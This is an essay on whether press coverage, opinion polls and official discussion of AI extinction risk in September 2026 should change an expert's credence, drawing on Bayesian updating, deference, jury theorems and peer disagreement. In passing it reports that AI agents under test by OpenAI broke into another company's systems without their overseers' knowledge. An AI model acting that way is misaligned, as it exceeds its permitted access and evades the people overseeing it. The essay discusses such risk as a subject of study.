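# Public attention as evidence about AI risk: whether press coverage and government discussion should change researchers' beliefs

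## What counts as public attention, and how it could be evidence

Here, AI risk means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. For years, people argued about it mostly on specialist forums and in a small academic literature. In September 2026 it led evening newscasts, came up at the UN Security Council and featured in a series of opinion polls. Public attention, meaning press coverage, public opinion and official discussion together, had never been so high. People who agree on almost everything else about AI disagree about whether this attention is also evidence, meaning something that should change what an expert believes about the danger.

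Suppose that in August 2026 a researcher who knows the arguments and has read the technical papers put AI risk over the next few decades at 10%. NDTV reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans did not seem unreasonable to him. Within two weeks, the researcher's topic fills the news. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes a congressman fielding questions about it at his daughter's field hockey game and a minister hearing them at Bible study. The researcher learns nothing new about neural networks from the coverage, but she does learn that a great many people now treat the danger as serious. The question is whether this should change her estimate.

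### Press, public and officials

The three parts of public attention come from different people with different reasons for their interest, so it helps to consider them separately.

Press coverage is the easiest form of public attention to see. On September 14, 2026, AI danger was the "consensus top story" on the ABC, NBC and CBS evening news, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). The piece, written for a conservative media monitor, treated the fears as hysterical. This attention began six days earlier, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. According to the Journal's report, his posts and a colleague's drew hundreds of millions of views, and traffic to Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the article.

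Heavy coverage doesn't imply agreement, because a count of headlines includes articles that express scepticism as well as those that express fear. The Journal's report described the view that AI will cause human extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accused the technology industry of talking reporters into doomsday stories with hardly any basis in fact. In the Irish Times, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) discussed how short of answers the coverage left readers.

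Polls differ on how many people see AI as a threat to human survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of American adults said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Public First had run a poll for POLITICO that used a scale of risk levels. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that 63% of Americans in that poll chose at least a "moderate risk" that AI will destroy humanity, and 17% thought it "almost certain". The share choosing at least "moderate risk" ranged from 55% to 65% across the six countries surveyed, according to a Ukrainian report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). But in a survey that ended on June 3, only 27% of registered voters called AI-caused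 extinction likely, according to Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

Three months of alarming news may explain some of the gap between 27% and 73%, but differences in wording surely explain much of it. A person can be somewhat concerned about an outcome she gives a one in a thousand chance, simply because the outcome is so bad, and "moderate risk" has no agreed numerical meaning. These percentages are shares of respondents, not the public's estimate of the probability of extinction, so a poll in which 73% are concerned is compatible with an average estimate of 2% or of 40%.

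Respondents also don't always have in mind AI risk as researchers define it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The worry is often shallow, too. In Jain's survey, just 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues.

Public attention also includes official discussion, which comes with the power to act. On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the fifteen-member UN Security Council, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Here too, dissent and remarks on other subjects count toward the volume of discussion. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that King Charles spoke that month of "existential dangers", but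 he meant AI falling into the wrong hands. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and that President Trump, when asked on September 11 whether extinction concerned him, said it did not.

### Three waves

The largest surge of attention to AI risk came in September 2026. There were two earlier surges, and how they unfolded affects how much anyone should infer from this one.

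In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines much cleverer than people might escape human control. That October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Newspapers covered the warnings eagerly, but governments did very little, and the public seems not to have taken much notice either. In 2016 the polling company YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% picked robots or AI.

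OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 helped set off the 2023 wave of public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

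All this seems to have changed public opinion in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) linked a ten-point rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival with the extinction statement and the headlines about it. In the United States, concern stayed roughly level through 2023, the busiest year officials had yet spent on AI risk, and then fell. On April 3, 2023, eight weeks before the extinction statement, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said very or somewhat. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on November 20, after the statement, the hearings and the summit, 43% said so, a difference about the size of the sampling error. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs reported.

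According to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, the people who predicted catastrophe then appeared to be losing the argument for most of two years, while attention went to how AI might help or harm the economy. YouGov did record concern rising again during 2025, but the turning point came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers in charge. Reports on the incident came out through August, Coxon resigned in September, and a few days later Amodei publicly called for slower development.

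Governments acted within weeks. Two days after the Security Council briefing, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

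The public was still paying attention to AI in early October. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

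YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress. If opinion simply followed the technology, concern should have risen in both, so politics probably explains some of the change. However, Talking Points Memo saw little difference between the parties in the POLITICO survey.

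### How an observation changes a probability

The researcher's 10% is her credence that advanced AI will bring about the catastrophe, meaning the probability she assigns to that claim. Whether any of this should change her credence depends on how probable the observations are if the claim is true, compared with how probable they are if it is false. Statisticians call the first probability divided by the second the likelihood ratio.

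The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, has her multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose she judges that attention on the scale of September 2026 was twice as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. If she judges the attention only 1.2 times as probable, she ends just under 12%. If she judges it equally probable either way, she stays at 10% however much coverage there is. She might also think that societies which panic early tend to save themselves, which would make attention more probable if the catastrophe is not coming. If she therefore judges the attention half as probable if the catastrophe is coming, she falls to about 5%.

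The ratio therefore depends on why headlines would be twice as probable in the dangerous worlds. A catastrophe in the 2040s cannot cause a headline in 2026, so headlines can be more probable in those worlds only if something in the present makes both the headlines and the later disaster more likely. Systems that are hard to control would do this, by producing embarrassing incidents now and perhaps something much worse later. If Bode is right that the industry persuaded the press to tell its story, the same headlines would have appeared whether or not the systems were dangerous, and the ratio is close to 1.

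Some commentators have drawn the opposite conclusion. A round-up of world coverage in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, includes a Wall Street Journal passage that took the alarm of company employees as proof in itself that the risks might be colossal. It also includes a Der Spiegel columnist who wrote that he would have dismissed the whole thing as publicity through fear half a year earlier, but that hacking attacks by swarms of AI agents had changed his mind. His reason is a good one for a newspaper reader but a weaker one for the researcher, who knew about the attacks in August. If the attacks are what makes the coverage convincing, she has already taken them into account.

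Conservation of expected evidence is a further constraint. A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold after the evidence comes in, weighted by how probable she thinks each is. Suppose that in January 2026 she gave the catastrophe a 10% chance, and gave a wave of attention by the end of September an 80% chance if the catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it is not. She then expected the wave with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 44%. Her credence in the catastrophe should rise to about 18% if the wave arrives and fall to about 3.6% if it doesn't. Weighted by 44% and 56%, these two credences average to her original 10%.

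If public alarm is evidence of danger, public quiet must be evidence against it. A researcher who wants to raise her credence because of September 2026 should ask whether she lowered it in 2024, when American concern was falling and the press had moved on to the economy. If she thought then that public indifference proved nothing, she needs a reason to treat public alarm as evidence. She can legitimately respond much more to alarm than to quiet if she already considered a wave of alarm improbable, whether or not catastrophe was coming. If she had put its probability at 10% with a coming catastrophe and 5% without one, its arrival would raise her credence from 10% to 18%, while a quiet year would lower it only to 9.5%. But she has to have thought the wave improbable beforehand, and it is easy to misremember that afterwards.

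### What attention might be about

How likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is depends on several beliefs, and public attention may bear on each of them differently. One is about how likely advanced AI, once it exists, is to escape control if nobody stops it. Respondents to a telephone poll have no special knowledge of this. Employees of AI companies and officials who receive confidential briefings may have some, and press coverage could pass a little of it on to outsiders.

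Public attention might also change beliefs about how soon such systems will arrive. Attention may rise because AI has become visibly more capable, and the Bloomberg article lists the release of OpenAI's Astra model among the causes of September's alarm. Researchers in the field can measure capability directly and have little need of newspapers, but someone further away might reasonably learn from them that progress has been faster than she thought. Faster progress would also matter for the danger, since forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute roughly doubled their odds of an AI catastrophe when asked to assume rapid progress.

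Polls and speeches are also close to direct evidence of how society will respond. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In LBC's British poll, 69% wanted more regulation, and almost one in four adults said they had cut down on AI or given it up because of the warnings. Jain's 6% is a reason for caution about how much these feelings will affect votes. Still, a researcher who assumed in 2024 that nobody would ever care was wrong.

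News about danger raises the overall estimate, while news about society's response tends to lower it, because a society that reacts is more likely to avert the disaster. Suppose the researcher's 10% is the product of three estimates: an 80% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in the period she has in mind, a 25% chance that it is then disposed to escape control, and a 50% chance that society fails to prevent the catastrophe. After September's news, she raises the 25% to 30%, because insiders sound more worried than she had thought, and lowers the 50% to 40%, because governments have started to act. Her overall estimate falls only from 10% to 9.6%, even though she has changed two of the three estimates behind it.

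## The case for updating on wide attention

After September's news, the researcher raised one of her estimates because insiders sounded more worried than she had expected. She was deferring, which means she moved towards a view because other people held it, without hearing a new argument for it. Many scientists would be embarrassed to admit to this. Defenders of deference think people defer far too little, and part of their case is mathematical.

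### Elite common sense

In a well-known 2013 defence of deference, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that people should start from the opinion that a wide range of trustworthy people would reach if they tried hard to be accurate and had the same evidence. He called the standards of such people "elite common sense" and treated them as a prior, meaning the opinion someone holds before she adds what she knows herself. Special knowledge can move her away from that prior, but only as far as it would move those people if they had it too.

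Beckstead wanted to pick these people by signs of good judgment that almost anyone would accept, such as academic or business success, or a good record in any competitive field that rewards accurate predictions. He suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent as a rough working group. The researcher's own admiration for someone is not a criterion, since people tend to admire those who share their blind spots. Beckstead also gave more weight to opinions on matters where being wrong would hurt the person who holds them, so a banker's view of interest rates should count for more than his view of God.

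He cared more about what people conclude than about the reasons they offer. In one of his examples, villagers in Java treated night blindness in children by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting researchers couldn't see why this would work until they noticed that the villagers then fed the rest of the liver to the child. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which the children lacked. The treatment worked even though the villagers explained it wrongly, and the public might likewise be right about AI for reasons a specialist would reject. But the villagers could watch children recover. People who fear extinction have had no trials to learn from, so there is less reason to expect their fear to be right when their reasons are poor.

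Beckstead's rule used to count against believing in AI risk. In 2013 few of the elite he had in mind took the idea seriously, and he warned that the online communities where it was popular had biases. A believer who accepted this would have lowered her estimate of the risk. By September 2026 a Nobel laureate was calling a 10% chance of extinction reasonable, and the heads of two AI companies were briefing the Security Council. Anyone who told believers to defer to the elite when it was indifferent can't consistently tell them to ignore it once it starts to worry.

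### One opinion among equals

Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, argued in 2017 that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any one of her epistemic peers, meaning people who are as likely as she is to be right on the question. Suppose two equally good judges of trees have told each other everything they noticed about a tree, and one still thinks it 80% likely to be an oak while the other says 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees, but knows that the judges are equally good, would say 60%. Lewis thinks the judges should also say 60%, because the fact that an opinion is one's own is not evidence about the tree.

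The benefit grows with the number of peers. Lewis compares the brain to a cheap thermometer. One reading may be far off, but the errors in many readings partly cancel. If a hundred people make errors that are independent and equally large, their average will typically be a tenth as far off as a single estimate. If the researcher at 10% has nine peers whose estimates average 20%, she should move to 19%, since hers is one opinion in ten.

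A safety researcher may reply that the others are biased. Lewis would ask why she thinks she is less biased. If officials exaggerate dangers to win budgets, safety researchers may exaggerate them to win grants, and a bias she shares with officials is no reason to prefer her own judgment. If she believes she has an argument they have missed, she can show it to them and see whether they change their minds.

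Lewis admits that only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement hold views as deferential as his, so a modest person would seem bound to give up modesty. He responds by exempting modesty from its own requirement to defer, which he concedes is inelegant.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the result that people still cite for the wisdom of crowds. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) gives a modern version, in which a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the votes are independent and each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

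Take 101 voters who are each right with probability *p*. The majority is correct if at least 51 of them are, so its chance of being correct is

the sum, for *k* from 51 to 101, of C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*),

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. At *p* = 0.55 the answer is about 84%. On average between 55 and 56 voters are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the correct side loses only when the result falls about one standard deviation below average. At *p* = 0.45 the same reasoning runs the other way, and the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

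The majority of a large group can be reliable even if each member is only slightly competent. According to the *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority is more than 80% likely to be right with 71 voters if each is right 55% of the time, and with 1,771 voters if each is right 51% of the time. So if the public knows anything at all about AI risk, the theorem seems to make its opinion valuable.

Suppose that 101 such voters decide by a majority that the catastrophe is coming, and that each would be right 55% of the time whether it is coming or not. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 84 to 16, or a little over 5, and would raise the researcher's probability from 10% to about 37%. A real opinion poll would raise it far more. If 1,000 independent voters of the same quality split 73% to 27%, her odds would rise by a factor of about 10 to the power of 40, which is far more certainty than anyone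 should take from a telephone poll.

The assumption of independence fails because respondents watch the same broadcasts, and the assumption of competence is no safer. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people can be right more often than not across all the questions they face and still be mostly wrong on a class of misleading ones. AI risk could belong to that class, because the evidence is technical and most people first encountered the idea in films. No survey can measure whether respondents are right 55% or 45% of the time on a question whose answer nobody yet knows, but this small difference changes how the researcher should update. If respondents are right 45% of the time, a majority predicting catastrophe should lower her estimate from 10% to about 2%. If she considers 55% and 45% equally likely, the majority's verdict should leave her estimate at 10%.

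Polls about AI also differ from the votes Condorcet had in mind, which were about whether a claim is true. The Quinnipiac respondents said how concerned they were, and many of them might answer "no" if asked whether the catastrophe is coming.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered people who, unlike Condorcet's voters, hear one another's opinions. He proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two have quite different information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

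Aumann illustrated this with a coin. Two people start out considering every possible bias equally likely, and each then sees one toss. The first sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the second sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

If each has instead seen four tosses, and the first saw three heads while the second saw three tails, they again say 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. Aumann allowed that each might at first give more weight to her own observations, but his theorem implies that they will end up agreeing if they keep exchanging revised estimates.

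How far they should move depends on how many tosses each has seen. If the first person has seen three heads and a tail and the second has seen a single tail, the five tosses together give an estimate of 4/7, or about 57%, rather than the 50% halfway between their separate estimates. Similarly, if a columnist and a government scientist both put AI risk at 30%, a researcher should ask how much evidence each of them has seen.

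A researcher can have reason to change her estimate even when other people share it. Suppose she and a government scientist would both have put AI risk at 2% before seeing any evidence. She reached 10% from published papers, and he reached 10% from confidential tests that don't overlap with them. Each body of evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.4, so together they should raise both estimates to about 38%. If he had read the same papers, his agreement would add nothing.

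The theorem's assumptions are strong, but Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that most of them can be relaxed. Two people who are only fairly sure of each other's opinions should still end up with similar opinions. So should people with many biases, as long as part of each mind can recognise and correct for them. The common prior assumption makes a big difference, because two people who would draw different conclusions from identical evidence can disagree forever. Aumann noted that people who respect one another do disagree heartily about probabilities, which might count against this assumption.

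It seems doubtful that people who disagree about AI risk share a common prior. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It traced their disagreement mostly to different causal models, forecasts and ideas of what intelligence and control are, and much less to moral values. It also describes an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and converged very little. Either the experts had different priors, or they didn't respond to each other's opinions as the people in Aumann's theorem would.

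Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that Aumann's proof requires more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge what that prior is and that everyone updates on it by Bayes' rule. Nobody knows this about newspaper readers. Common knowledge of credences is missing too, because the Quinnipiac respondents never stated a probability and have never heard the researcher's. The head of an AI company, meanwhile, may not say what he believes.

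So the theorem doesn't oblige the researcher to agree with the public, or with anyone else in this dispute. The simpler idea behind it still stands. Cowen and Hanson explain it with two neighbours, John and Mary, who glimpse a car speeding away. If their eyesight is equally good, Mary has no reason to trust her own glimpse over John's just because it was hers. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreement persists because people assume they reason better than others, a habit those same people condemn in others.

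Their theory also offers a practical test. If two people share a prior and use each other's opinions properly, neither can predict in which direction the other's next opinion will differ from her own. If a researcher is sure that a well-informed official's next statement will express more worry than she feels, she should ask why she isn't already more worried. She may have a good reason, such as that the official gains from sounding worried.

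### What governments may know

If opinions should be weighted by the evidence behind them, official attention can deserve more weight than press attention. Journalists get leaks, but most of what they know about AI soon reaches researchers too. A government can examine a model before its release and question the company that built it. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading companies' models and hears from the developers in private. If ministers became more worried after reading its confidential results, a researcher could infer something about those results without seeing them.

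Lewis discusses a historical case of this kind. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while the Manhattan Project's physicists would have said it was possible. An outsider who can't judge the physics can ask which group a third party with access to both believed, and the American government believed the physicists. But the project was secret, so an ordinary newspaper reader in 1943 would have seen no official attention to atomic bombs. What governments say in public can therefore be a poor guide to what they know.

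Private information is also weaker evidence when outsiders can see only how the government responds to it. Suppose confidential tests have a 50% chance of alarming results if the catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if it is not. Seeing alarming results would double the researcher's odds, but she sees only whether the government acts. It acts with probability 80% after alarming results and 40% otherwise, since governments also act for political reasons. The probability that it acts is therefore 60% if the catastrophe is coming and 50% if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.2, and seeing the government act raises her probability of catastrophe from 10% to just under 12%.

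Much of September's official discussion deserves less weight. It followed the same resignation and hacking incident that led the evening news, and a congressman who repeats his constituents' worries adds no secret knowledge. When a government publishes its test results, a researcher can read them herself, and she then learns little more from the officials' reaction.

### When officials dismiss the danger

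Anyone who treats official alarm as a sign of private information has to treat official calm the same way. With the numbers above, inaction has a probability of 40% if the catastrophe is coming and 50% if it is not, so it should lower the researcher's estimate from 10% to about 8%.

President Trump can see more secret information than almost anyone. On September 11, 2026, he said that extinction did not concern him, and by September 14 he had rejected guardrails on AI (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). If American agencies had found something terrifying in AI laboratories, one would expect him to sound different, on average. So his remarks are some evidence that they haven't.

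Officials' positions on AI are weak evidence about its danger, whichever side they take. A president could reject guardrails because he fears losing a race with China, whatever he thinks of the danger. Distrust of large companies might explain Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill to ban superintelligence just as well as concern about the danger would. Trump has long opposed regulation and Sanders has long attacked corporate power, so each would probably have taken the same side regardless of the secret test results. A researcher who counts the bill as evidence but ignores the president's position is selecting evidence based on the conclusion it supports.

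An official's actions are more informative when they go against his earlier position. Trump signed the White House accord on September 29, about two weeks after he dismissed guardrails, and by then his government had also announced the incident channel with China. This suggests that something had changed, though it could have been public opinion. The accord is voluntary, so signing it committed him to little. It would be reasonable to treat his actions in September as close to neutral evidence overall.

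### Who is competent to judge?

The main objection to deferring to wide attention is that the public isn't competent to judge AI risk. People judge used cars and job applicants fairly well because they have had practice and have suffered from their mistakes, but nobody has had practice with machines smarter than people. Poll answers also shift a lot with the wording, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

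*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. If people who build these systems haven't encountered the main arguments, the average voter probably hasn't either.

Defenders of deference reply that they never proposed deferring to everybody. Beckstead restricts his coalition to people with a record of good judgment. Lewis looks for the people most expert on the question, and where they disagree he recommends having little confidence in any answer. On this view, the public's incompetence is a reason for a researcher to choose carefully whom she defers to rather than to trust her own judgment.

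But the answer can depend on which group is chosen. In the survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because the arguments are good and people who learn them become worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. Lewis describes the same problem with belief in God. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are drawn to the subject. *Why They Disagree* describes months of discussion in which sceptics heard the arguments at length and mostly stayed sceptical, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. However, the groups were small, and the worried participants mostly stayed worried too.

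Beckstead's broad coalition avoids some of this, because its members weren't selected for their interest in AI. But most of them have never studied the question. Beckstead asks what they would think if they had the researcher's evidence, and no poll can measure that. The researcher can get some idea by explaining her case to sensible people from other fields and seeing how many it convinces.

Once the researcher has chosen a careful group, public attention adds little evidence. Suppose the group's average estimate rises from 5% to 8% during September, and she gives it the same weight as her own 10%. Her overall estimate rises from 7.5% to 9%, and it would rise by the same amount without any press coverage. Beckstead suspected that ordinary people often hold much the same opinions as very able people because they copy those they trust. If so, a poll is a slow and imprecise measure of what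 able people think, and she can simply ask them. She may still learn from the news that a particular scientist or official has changed his mind. That may matter a good deal, but the evidence is his judgment rather than the prominence of the coverage.

For a newspaper reader who knows no careful experts, wide attention can be a reasonable first sign that people whose judgment she would trust have begun to worry, and a reason to find out whether they have.

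## The case for relying on one's own model

Unlike newspaper readers, AI researchers read the technical papers long ago and have argued about them with colleagues. If the public starts to worry because of an argument researchers examined years earlier, it would be odd for the researchers to become more worried too.

### Screening off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, argued in a short 2007 essay that a speaker's reputation matters little once a listener can judge the evidence directly. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and anyone would sooner believe the geologist. But if both then give full and equally good technical arguments, a listener who can follow them has hardly any reason to prefer the geologist's claim. The geologist's reputation was a sign that good evidence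 probably existed, and the listener now has that evidence.

Yudkowsky explained this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, whether or not it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler screens off the night. Evidence is screened off when it bears on a claim only through something already known, so it adds no information.

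With AI risk, a real danger would produce evidence and arguments, and these would make people worry. The argument screens off the worry if

P(catastrophe | argument, worry) = P(catastrophe | argument).

Once the researcher has taken the argument into account, learning that people are worried does not change her probability if the worry has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the argument. In the earlier example of confidential tests, a researcher who reads the alarming results herself raises her probability from 10% to 18%, and she stays at 18% when the government acts on them.

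Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, compares other people's beliefs to the age of a teenage driver. Insurers charge teenagers more because they can't see how recklessly a particular teenager drives. If they could, his age would add no information, and charging him for both his age and his driving would count the same recklessness twice. A researcher who raises her estimate of AI risk because of the Hugging Face break-in, and again because the break-in frightened the public, also counts the same evidence twice.

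### Evidence the researcher lacks

Screening off fails if people worry because of something the researcher hasn't seen. If Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic partly because of what he saw there, his alarm carries information that no published argument contains. Kelly is reluctant to defer to anyone with only the same evidence, but he agrees that another person's belief can stand in for evidence one can't get. Most people who read Coxon's posts, though, know nothing about Anthropic beyond what he wrote, so the researcher can respond to his alarm and ignore theirs.

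Yudkowsky accepted that people can never stop relying on authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging one step of an argument can require thirty years of experience. People also seldom publish everything that persuaded them. Yudkowsky would give a statement about probability slightly more credence if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he made it himself. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and he could show it with algebra regardless of Jaynes's authority.

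Some counterevidence hasn't been written down. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky expected a fast take-off, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it was unreasonable to be very confident of this at the time, because the arguments had significant gaps. People later published the case for a slow take-off, and a number of readers found it persuasive. Someone who had checked every published argument in 2005 might have thought she could safely ignore the doubters, even though some of them would have been right to sense that something was missing.

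### When equals disagree

The researcher may have misread the evidence even if she has all of it. Philosophers have debated for two decades what someone should do when an epistemic peer with the same evidence reaches a different conclusion. Gregory Lewis takes one side of this debate in his case for modesty.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends who split a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in his head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagree, each turns out to be right half the time. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The first friend's confidence in his own sum doesn't help, because he knew beforehand that he would feel confident in any disagreement.

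Christensen's rule is to judge who probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Two friends who disagree about each person's share of a restaurant bill can consider their past records, or who has drunk more wine. If one of them says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can keep his own answer of $43. He has checked it against common sense, which is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he has no reason to think that she did the same. By the same rule, an AI researcher can discount a columnist who plainly hasn't read the work he is writing about, but she can't discount a careful colleague merely because his conclusion looks wrong to her.

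Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses an example to defend giving peers' opinions the same weight as one's own. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and note who they think won, without ever learning the official results. Suppose one of them decides that whenever they disagree, she is 70% likely to be right. After enough races, she will be almost certain that she has the better record and is therefore the better judge, even though she has learned only that they often disagree. A researcher who treats every disagreement with outsiders as further proof of their poor judgement makes the same error.

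Kelly replies that the two people are not in the same position if one of them has read the evidence correctly, just as one of two equally good chess players can still win a game. He asks the reader to imagine a world with the same arguments about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers, but where everyone who has studied it happens to favour the same answer. A student who has worked through all the arguments should surely reach the same conclusion in that world as in this one.

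Probably the best argument for ignoring September's alarm is that the theoretical arguments about AI risk were much the same in 2024, when few people cared. A researcher who judged them correctly then has no reason to judge them differently just because more people have heard them. Kelly does think that real opponents are useful, since people tend to neglect a case that nobody around them defends. The researcher might reasonably recheck the arguments because of the alarm, but if she found a mistake, her reason to change her mind would be the mistake rather than the alarm.

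As advice, though, "follow the evidence if you have read it correctly" has a problem, because someone who has misread the evidence will think the advice favours her. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, takes more account of this problem. A mathematician proves a conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each examines it independently and rejects it. The proof is sound, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes and the rejections suggest that she has made one here.

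Kelly now counts both the original evidence and the opinions of peers, but he still rejects simply averaging the opinions. If the evidence supports 30%, and two peers misjudge it and say 70% and 90%, averaging would put them both at 80%, and the evidence they misread would no longer affect the result. Kelly accepts that many independent peers can outweigh a person's own reading almost entirely, so in such cases his advice is nearly the same as Elga's.

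Another defence is that both sides may be reasonable. One researcher gives more weight to theoretical arguments about what powerful AI would do, and another to the fact that no machine has ever done such things. Christensen doubts that this excuses either from revising their estimate. He describes two doctors with the same patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler diagnosis, and the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the data better. If the first doctor grants that his colleague's view is equally well supported, he can hardly insist on an excruciating treatment that makes sense only on his own view. Kelly thinks evidence often permits a range of reasonable credences, but his example involves two people who differ slightly, so it is hard to apply to researchers at 1% and 60%.

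One objection to the equal weight view is that it seems to require people to suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial. Elga answers that people have fewer peers than they suppose. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't consider Beth as likely as herself to be right about abortion, however clever Beth is. Similarly, someone who expects human-level AI within a few years and someone who thinks it a fantasy will disagree about so many questions related to AI risk that neither regards the other as a peer. Elga adds that people who agree on most of the surrounding issues still have to revise their views a good deal when they disagree. But it is uncomfortable that worried researchers and sceptics would each defer mainly to people who already share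 their outlook.

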